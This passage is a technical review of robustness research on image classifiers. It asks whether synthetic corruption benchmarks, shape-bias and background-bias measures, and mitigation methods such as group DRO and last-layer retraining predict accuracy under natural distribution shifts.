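An average over 20 corruptions could hide a few useful predictors, so Taori and colleagues also computed the correlations for each corruption. Some were stronger than the correlation for the average. For brightness changes, r was 0.56 with ImageNetV2 and 0.48 with ObjectNet, and for saturation it was 0.55 and 0.43. Gaussian noise was a very poor predictor for both datasets.

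The brightness correlations are an unreliable guide because they depend heavily on how the images were prepared. They come from the published ImageNet-C files, which store the altered images as JPEGs. When Taori and colleagues applied the same change in memory, without saving the images, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11. The team also compared more than forty altered-image measures with each natural test, so the best one will look good partly by luck. No measure did well on every test. Fog and contrast changes, for example, had weak positive correlations with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but correlations of about −0.5 to −0.6 with the worst-frame video tests.

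Even a strong correlation would not show that training on a predictive corruption improves robustness to natural shifts. The collection included ResNet-50 networks each trained on a single corruption, and their results on ImageNetV2 are discouraging.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.36 points |
| With brightness changes | 75.3% | −0.28 points |
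| With saturation changes | 74.9% | −0.27 points |
| With defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.30 points |

Training on brightness and saturation, which were among the most predictive corruptions, moved ρ by less than a tenth of a point. Training on defocus blur did raise ρ, but the network lost more than half of its standard accuracy, which made it too inaccurate to be useful. The networks also barely improved on other artificial corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that training on one corruption or a small set mostly made networks robust only to those corruptions.

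### Adversarial training as a partial exception

The 0.84 in the first table comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, which had a high ρ on the ImageNet-Vid frames but were less accurate there than ordinary networks. The YouTube test showed a weaker form of the same pattern. There, ρ averaged +4.9 points, while relative robustness (τ), the change in accuracy on shifted data due to the intervention, averaged −0.7 for the ResNet-50 models.

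Results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. One network, which combined adversarial training with extra layers that smooth out noise in its internal signals, reached a ρ of +22.7 points and a τ of +5.7. Random guessing cannot raise τ, so this network learned something that helps with renditions. AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial images, had the highest ImageNet-R accuracy of any model trained without extra data, 57.8%, with a ρ of +7.5.

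Adversarial training doesn't always produce these gains. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that it raised a plain ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 68.6% on ImageNet-R and from 7.9% to 25.1% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

### Where artificial augmentation did help

*The Many Faces of Robustness* is also the main reply to the claim that synthetic robustness doesn't transfer. It argues against an early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues, using four new natural test sets, including ImageNet-R. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that the researchers found on Flickr by searching for an ImageNet class name plus the word "blurry". In StreetView StoreFronts, a network has to identify the type of business from its shopfront. The training images are from the US, Mexico and Canada in 2019, and the test images change the year, the camera or the country, one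 at a time. DeepFashion Remixed does something similar for clothes, changing the size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment is hidden.

The paper also introduces DeepAugment, an augmentation method that passes each training photograph through a second network, built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly altering that network's weights and activations. This produces a distorted but recognisable copy, and the classifier trains on both the copies and the originals. The distortions are distinct from the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the classifier isn't simply training on the corruptions used to test it.

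The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 with and without DeepAugment. The researchers trained a separate pair of networks for the shopfronts.

| Test | Ordinary training | With DeepAugment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard test | 23.9% | 23.3% | −0.6 |
| ImageNet photographs with artificial blur | 65% | 55% | −10 |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7% | 54.2% | −4.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 57.8% | −6.1 |
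| ImageNet-A | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| Shopfronts, same source as training | 27.2% | 30.5% | +3.3 |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 59.1% | +2.4 |

Better standard accuracy can't explain the gain on renditions. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple edits, cut error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, while error on ordinary photographs of the same classes rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%. Taori and colleagues later added these networks to their own collection and also found a gain, with a ρ of +10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and +11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101.

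Artificial and natural changes are most alike for blur, and there the synthetic test does predict the natural one. Nine versions of ResNet-50 with different training or design ranked in almost the same order on artificial and real blur. But the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix cut error by 20 points on artificial blur and by only 7 on real blur. With only 1,000 real images, each error rate has a margin of about 3 points, so the order in the middle of the ranking could easily be noise, but the gap between the best network and the ordinary one is probably genuine.

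Augmentation did little on the other two datasets. On French shopfronts, error roughly doubled for every network and no method helped much. AugMix did best, with an error of 55.4% against 56.7% for ordinary training. On the clothing photographs, mean average precision (higher is better) fell from 77.6 to 55.1 under shift for an ordinary network. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, but the gap between them did not narrow, which suggests that it made the network more accurate without making it more robust.

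### How far do the two studies disagree?

Two studies disagree on this question less than their wording suggests, because their results on individual tests are mostly consistent. *The Many Faces of Robustness* calls its results "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks", whereas Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often little or no transfer. Both find that augmentation helps on renditions and does next to nothing for ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues also find that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* did not test in its own experiments.

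The ResNeXt-101's robustness gains depended sharply on the shift. DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on corrupted images by 16 points, from 49.7% to 65.6%. Its effective robustness (ρ) rose by 11 points on renditions but by only about 0.6 points on ImageNetV2, from −0.34 to +0.25.

The correlation also depends on which networks are included. Across all the non-standard networks, ρ on corruptions and ρ on ImageNet-R correlate at 0.35. Among networks with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training, the figure is 0.76. Someone choosing between augmentation methods for a classifier of drawings and toys could reasonably use corrupted images as a first filter, but would have no reason to do so for ImageNetV2.

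The most likely explanation is that transfer depends on which features the alteration changes. Paintings and toys differ from photographs in texture and fine detail, which augmentation also alters during training. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which none of the augmentations imitate. *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives roughly this explanation, but also considers that its augmentations may have been too narrow. It recommends that researchers test on several shifts, because no method it tried helped on all of them.

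### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If the match between artificial and natural changes matters, a better mixture of corruptions might better predict robustness to natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to build such a mixture in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They observed that many corruptions are nearly duplicates, so a benchmark with five kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures resistance to noise.

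To find the duplicates they used an overlap score. Take two corruptions, c₁ and c₂, and train three networks of the same design: m₁ with c₁ among its training images, m₂ with c₂, and a standard one with neither. Let R be a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{std}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{std}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{std}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{std}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

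Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the corruption being tested. In an invented example, the standard network has an R of 0.50 on blur, the blur-trained network 0.90 and the noise-trained network 0.70. Training on noise therefore gives half the benefit of training on blur (0.20 out of 0.40). If blur training gives 30% of the benefit of noise training when the networks are tested on noise, the overlap is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

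Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and sorted corruptions with similar scores into six groups. Five groups have an obvious theme: spatial changes (such as rotation), blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortion. The sixth has no clear theme. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 other networks lost on each corruption. On average, these losses correlated at 0.67 for two corruptions from the same group and 0.10 for two from different groups.

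They then randomly generated 1,000 benchmarks for each recipe and correlated the 21 networks' loss of accuracy on each benchmark with their loss on natural test sets. The last column gives the range for two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (which uses sequences of slightly altered images).

| Natural test | 2 groups, 3 corruptions each | 6 groups, 1 each | 6 groups, 3 each | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
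|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.70 |

Among benchmarks of the same size, those that drew corruptions from more groups better predicted robustness to natural shifts, and larger benchmarks predicted it better still. Balance between groups also helped, since the average correlation dropped from 0.74 to 0.68 in the most unbalanced benchmarks when Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions to give some groups more members than others. Their benchmarks clearly predicted better than older ones for drawings, renditions and ImageNet-A, but worse for ImageNetV2, which they could not explain.

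These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two are not comparable, because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy, which depends on standard accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had comparable standard accuracy, but their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Taori and colleagues list networks of that description with standard accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2%. Differences in standard accuracy could therefore account for a good part of the correlations. They would also explain the odd result for ImageNetV2, where standard accuracy predicts the drop almost perfectly, so a benchmark can score well just by tracking standard accuracy.

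The study also covers only 21 models. With so few, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.47 to 0.89, so the increase from 0.70 to 0.75 isn't enough reason by itself to switch benchmarks. The lesson more likely to hold up is that a benchmark that averages over many near-duplicates summarizes robustness poorly, even robustness to artificial changes. Because the study only correlates scores across existing networks, it doesn't show that training a network to do well on the improved mixture would help it on natural images.

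### What did move natural robustness

In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, only training on larger and more varied data raised effective robustness (ρ) on several natural shifts. The most accurate network, trained with 300 million extra Google images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted from its standard accuracy.

The size of the pretraining dataset alone doesn't explain which networks gained. Five networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, an extended ImageNet with about 14 million images, all had a negative ρ on ImageNetV2, while several pretrained on Instagram images had a ρ of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The contrast is much larger on renditions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that ImageNet-21K pretraining cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only about one point, while Instagram pretraining cut a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's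 collectors told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings, but Instagram has many, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for the Instagram networks.

The original CLIP networks lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet networks lose 12. CLIP differs from those networks in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, which images they were, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to place matching pairs close together.

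"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out the number of training images as the source of CLIP's robustness, citing earlier evidence that training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness (ρ). Testing the effect of captions required a set of images with both labels and captions. None existed, so one was built by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One network was then trained on these images with their captions, in the manner of CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of network followed the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, far below the original CLIP networks. Starting from the original CLIP's text component, which had learned from 400 million captions,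 raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

The remaining candidates did no better. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some prompts raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet without captions, using several contrastive methods, had little or no ρ.

In the most telling experiment, Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on about 15 million images from YFCC, without their captions. YFCC is a web collection on which CLIP-style training gives a higher ρ than ImageNet training. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and trained an ordinary classifier on those labels, without using a language model. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP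 trained on the full captioned collection. The two had similar effective robustness.

This is good evidence that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to collect varied images. The 2025 experiment that trained CLIP and DINO under identical settings supports the same conclusion. However, the networks trained on ImageNet captions were weak, reaching about 31.5% on ImageNet with the full text, and a benefit from language could in principle appear only at larger scale. Fang and colleagues also measured ρ from the ImageNet line, and Shi and colleagues later showed how much that choice inflates ρ for networks trained on web images. Fang and colleagues' comparisons between training methods on the same images still hold, because both networks are measured against the same baseline.

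Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but they compared particular collections and didn't measure diversity. YFCC might help because it is broader in general, or because it happens to contain more images like those in the test sets. If breadth is the reason, a company could expect a broad web collection to protect its classifier against changes it has not foreseen. If the similar images are the reason instead, the company would have to know roughly what the new photographs will look like and collect similar ones.

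## Do measured texture and background biases predict natural robustness?

Augmentation helped on paintings and toys, which differ from photographs mainly in texture and fine detail, so a network that relies less on texture might do better on them. If tests of how much a network relies on texture and backgrounds predicted its accuracy on new photographs, developers could screen networks for shortcuts without collecting those photographs.

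### How the cue-conflict test works

The standard measure of texture reliance is the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, which sets shape against texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds (ten for each of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, chair and truck) and 48 textures (three per category). The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, and those for man-made objects were often many of the objects side by side, such as bottles. The researchers kept only images that all four test networks classified correctly, so a wrong answer on a hybrid of photograph and texture isn't just a failure to recognise the original.

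They made the hybrids by style transfer, which gives one image the fine-grained statistics of another while keeping its layout. Five hybrids for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category make up the 1,280 images. The analysis leaves out hybrids whose shape and texture come from the same category. If a network assigns n_s hybrids to the shape's category and n_t to the texture's, then

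$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

A score of 1 means always choosing the shape, and 0 means always choosing the texture. On this scale, people score 0.96 (95.9%) and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.22 (22.1%). AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, had the highest shape bias among them, at 0.43.

To change this bias, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images had a shape bias of 0.81. It was also more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, although it had not trained on any of them. They attributed this robustness to its shape-based representation.

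Their results on ImageNet-C, where a lower corruption error is better, fit that explanation less well.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Ordinary and stylised | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Ordinary and stylised, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The strongly shape-biased network had a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary one, partly because its standard accuracy was low. It did better on noise but much worse on brightened images, with an error of 79.0 against 56.6. Training on both kinds of image clearly reduced corruption error, but the greater variety of training images could explain this as easily as shape bias.

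### Raising shape bias without raising robustness

To separate these explanations, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to increase shape bias without stylising images. They used edge maps, outline drawings that a separate network extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps an object's shape and discards its texture.

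They trained ResNet-18 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet classes. Except for the ordinary network, each trained first on one kind of altered image, then on altered images and ordinary photographs together. All of them reached about 87% standard accuracy, so standard accuracy can't explain their differences under corruption. The table shows their decisions on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those decisions, and their average accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

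| First training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

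Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 0.22 to 0.75 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network had a lower shape bias than any other network trained on altered images. Stylising images with other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as stylising them with paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation is a strong form of augmentation and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

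They rank the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one because it made more shape decisions, 46 against 34. The usual ratio, which also counts texture decisions, reverses that order because the stylised network almost never chose the texture. The counterexample holds on both measures, since the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the ordinary network on each but no more robust.

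Shape bias may measure how much weight a network gives to the shape features it has learned. Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the scaling and shifting parameters in the ordinary network's normalisation layers, which adjust the strength of its internal signals. Retraining on blurred images raised its accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on stylised images raised its shape decisions on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. The network had apparently already learned features that survive blur and features that carry shape, but gave them little weight. This is not a practical fix, because the retraining used the same distortion as the test.

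The main experiments are small, although an appendix extends them to 200 classes and to other networks, including ResNet-50. They also test only artificial corruptions, so training on outlines might still help a network recognise sketches, for instance.

### Forty-eight networks with one design

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) makes a wider comparison, using 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. Fifteen come from a series of adversarially trained networks, and twelve were trained with some kind of augmentation. The others include networks trained on stylised images, by contrastive methods, or with newer recipes. All were trained only on ImageNet data. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test on the same system with the same image preparation, because published scores often differ in how researchers resized and cropped the images.

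They sorted the tests into four groups and averaged each network's accuracy within a group.

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | ImageNet, ImageNet with corrected labels, ImageNetV2 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-C, ten further kinds of corruption, ImageNet-A |
| Concepts | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet |
| Adversarial robustness | ImageNet images edited to fool the network under test |

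For each group they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If d is the difference between a network's rank on shape bias and its rank on accuracy, and n is the number of networks, then without ties

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, they shuffled the pairing of the two scores many times. They treated the correlation as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave one at least as strong.

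Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy, so networks that behaved more like people on the cue-conflict test tended to be less accurate. The in-distribution test sets included ImageNetV2, but the correlation is weak evidence about robustness there because accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely follows standard accuracy.

The seven networks below, a selection from the paper's full results, cover most of the range of shape bias.

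| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 63.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| NoisyMix augmentation | 0.32 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 45.8% | 31.2% |
| Images with added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
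| Adversarial, largest edits | 0.72 | 54.5% | 41.9% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 48.6% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

Shape bias seems to matter for sketches and renditions. The network trained only on stylised images scores 16 points lower than the ordinary one on standard accuracy, but 4 points higher on ImageNet-R and 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. However, the network trained with noise and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix differ by 10 points on renditions and nearly 13 on sketches, even though their shape bias is almost the same. The newer recipe gives less shape bias than ordinary training but better results on both renditions and sketches.

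Among the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and performance on the concepts group, and none for the other groups. Some of that correlation probably arises because the concepts average includes Stylized-ImageNet. Its images lack the usual textures, so a shape-biased network should do well on it almost by definition. The network trained only on stylised images scores 91% on it, compared with 37% for the ordinary network.

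Among adversarially trained networks, however, accuracy first rises and then falls as shape bias increases. The network trained without adversarial edits has a shape bias of 0.21 and scores 35.8% on ImageNet-R. Modest edits raise these to 0.45 and 41.0%, while the largest edits give a shape bias of 0.72 and a score of 34.8%. The networks that scored best on renditions were those that balance shape and texture. A rank correlation can't detect a curve like this, so Gavrikov and Keuper also checked the scatterplots. The networks share every training setting except the size and type of the edits, so the curve may reflect the effects of adversarial training more than those of shape bias.

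The ImageNet-A results are the opposite of what the work of Geirhos and colleagues suggests. Only strongly texture-biased networks did much better than the rest. The best of them, trained with the newer recipe in the table, scored 16.7%, and the most texture-biased, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 6.3%. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.03%, while the member of the adversarial series trained without edits scored 1.9%, probably because ImageNet-A's images were selected using an ordinary ResNet-50.

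Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well networks recognise images that keep only fine detail, which people can barely make out. Networks with a little of this ability did better on every group except adversarial robustness, where they did worse. Overall, Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested predicts generalisation by itself, but they do not reject a causal role for shape bias, which might still help in combination with something else.

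However, their paper correlates raw accuracies and does not compute effective robustness. None of its correlation coefficients describes natural shift alone, because each group that contains a natural shift also contains ordinary or artificially altered images.

### Why the network's design matters

Gavrikov and Keuper compared models of a single design because biases vary between designs. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, tend to be less texture-biased than older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. If transformers are also more robust for some other reason, design is a confounder in any collection that mixes the two, just as standard accuracy is. Gavrikov and Keuper report that many correlations from earlier work disappeared once they held the design constant.

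In the figures that *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) gives for nine CLIP networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and average robustness is 0.93. Five of the networks are ResNets, with shape biases from 0.21 to 0.37, and four are transformers, with shape biases from 0.47 to 0.59. Among the ResNets, both scores rise steadily with size. But the transformer ViT-B/32 is less robust than the largest ResNet, despite its higher shape bias. It is also more shape-biased and less robust than ViT-B/16, which differs mainly in using smaller patches. The robustness tests appear to use altered images, so the correlation is little evidence of how well shape bias predicts robustness on new photographs.

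Because its 48 networks share one design, the study cannot test whether a design that encourages shape use also improves robustness. It also excludes networks trained on web images, which had the largest gains in effective robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper mention one ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images from YFCC. It generally performed better than the ordinary network but had the same shape bias, 0.21, so more data can help without making a network more shape-biased. Their appendix adds several ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet. They describe the results as in line with those for ResNet-50, but show them as scatterplots without separate correlations.

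Newer work has not settled this question for transformers or vision-language models. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a shape-focused training method improved average accuracy on 17 shifted test sets, but these come from a benchmark for comparing networks with people, and most of them consist of altered images. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that relates the shape bias of transformers or vision-language models to their effective robustness on unedited photographs.

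### Does the test measure what networks rely on?

A weak correlation with natural robustness could also mean that the cue-conflict test measures texture reliance poorly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many hybrids are hard to recognise and that one cue often obscures the other, as when an elephant's texture hides the shape of a keyboard. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the answers scored 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

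The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at textures, without getting any better at shapes. Limiting the answers to a few categories also distorts the results. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list changes its recorded answer to "cat". Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4% of the hybrids and the texture in 21% when they could choose among all classes, compared with 20% and 30% when the answers were restricted.

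The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images and scores for shape and texture. Each image scores 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class, so a correct class ranked third earns a third of a point, and these scores are averaged. Agreement between people on the benchmark's textures was 0.80.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the hybrids favour texture because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. The textures also carry colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

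Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. They conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

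That conclusion depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes its cue. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore arise because smoothing removed less of its cue than shuffling did. A network can also fail on shuffled images because they look so unlike its training data. Still, the two methods lead to very different conclusions about the same ResNet-50, so its shape bias of 0.22 is not a settled fact about how it classifies photographs.

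### The background test

Background reliance is easier to define, because an object's outline separates it from its surroundings. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They used a segmentation program to cut out each object and paste it onto the background of another image. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when the new background comes from an image of a random class instead of the same class.

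The same-class version controls for damage from cutting and pasting. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Its background gap is therefore 6.0 points, less than half the 13.9 points lost to the editing itself. Comparing the random-background score directly with the original would overstate the model's reliance on backgrounds more than threefold.

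Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on backgrounds alone, with no object in the image, reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, they could find a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps. MobileNet-v3, at 67.9% on ImageNet, had a gap of 13.6 points, and the most accurate of the five networks, at 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8. The trend is uneven, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but ranked third in accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and gap is −0.7, but with only five networks, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 23% of the time. More accurate networks also tended to do better on images with only a background, so they were better at using backgrounds but less misled by them.

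Training data affected the gap more than network design did. A ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 6.0 for one trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more images explained much of this difference. Training on images with random backgrounds nearly eliminated the gap. The resulting network gained 17.3 points on the random-background test but was less accurate on the original images.

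None of this shows that a smaller background gap helps on new photographs. Xiao and colleagues plotted accuracy on their edited images against ImageNet accuracy and fitted lines, but they did not test the networks on naturally shifted photographs or calculate effective robustness. A limited search found no later study that relates the background gap to effective robustness. A useful study would compare networks with similar standard accuracy but different gaps, for example by training one design with and without random backgrounds. ObjectNet would be a suitable test set because its backgrounds are controlled, but a network that ignored backgrounds could still fail there on a chair lying on its side.

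## Does a method that wins on planted shortcuts win on other data?

A company that wants to benefit from a good Waterbirds score has to apply the training method to its own photographs, where the method may not keep its advantage. The company therefore needs to know whether mitigation methods rank in the same order from one dataset to the next. Comparisons of finished networks, such as those based on shape bias or the background gap, are little help with this.

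### Two mitigation methods

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose a lopsided network has a loss of 0.90 on the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 on all other training images, while an even network has a loss of 0.10 on every group. The average loss is about 0.06 for the lopsided network and 0.10 for the even one, so ordinary training, which minimizes the average, favours the lopsided network. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 0.90 for the lopsided network and 0.10 for the even one, so it favours the even network. During training, it keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss.

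A large network can minimize its worst-group training loss without becoming robust. With default settings, both ordinary training and group DRO produced networks that classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, which left little loss to reduce in any group. Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group, against 60.0% for ordinary training, and on CelebA the two tied at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the penalty on large network weights ten-thousandfold for Waterbirds, which stops a network from fitting its training images perfectly. Group DRO rose to 84.6% and ordinary training fell to 21.3%. The margin therefore depends heavily on the penalty, and tuning it for the worst group requires validation images with group labels.

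Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on a different diagnosis, that the network learns the right features but its last layer, which turns features into a label, gives the shortcut too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It scored 73.8% on the worst group of the usual test images, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised the score of a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background from 38.4% to 94%.

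DFR therefore keeps the ordinary network and replaces only that last layer. Its steps are:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a small labelled set, usually part of the validation data, and sample it so that every group has the same number of images.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant features.

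Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the resulting weights. DFR reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. On the worst CelebA group, it reached 88.3%, compared with 46.9% for ordinary training and 88.9% for group DRO. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.2%, down from 98.1% for ordinary training.

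They also tried DFR on an ImageNet network, which comes close to a direct test of whether a method that wins on Waterbirds helps under natural shift. Retraining the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on objects pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the gain was small and appeared only when they used all 45,000 training images. Their explanation is that renditions differ from photographs mainly in ways other than background, so the method fixed a problem that caused few of the errors.

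Retraining the last layer on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images helped more. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 3.4 points while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.5, so better standard accuracy can't explain the gain. Training a whole network on the same mixture gave almost the same improvement, 3.8 points. But when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, the gain on ImageNet-R disappeared. DFR can therefore help on renditions if the retraining images imitate the relevant change and the network already has useful features for it, but its success on Waterbirds doesn't show whether either condition is met.

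### Ordinary training as a competitor

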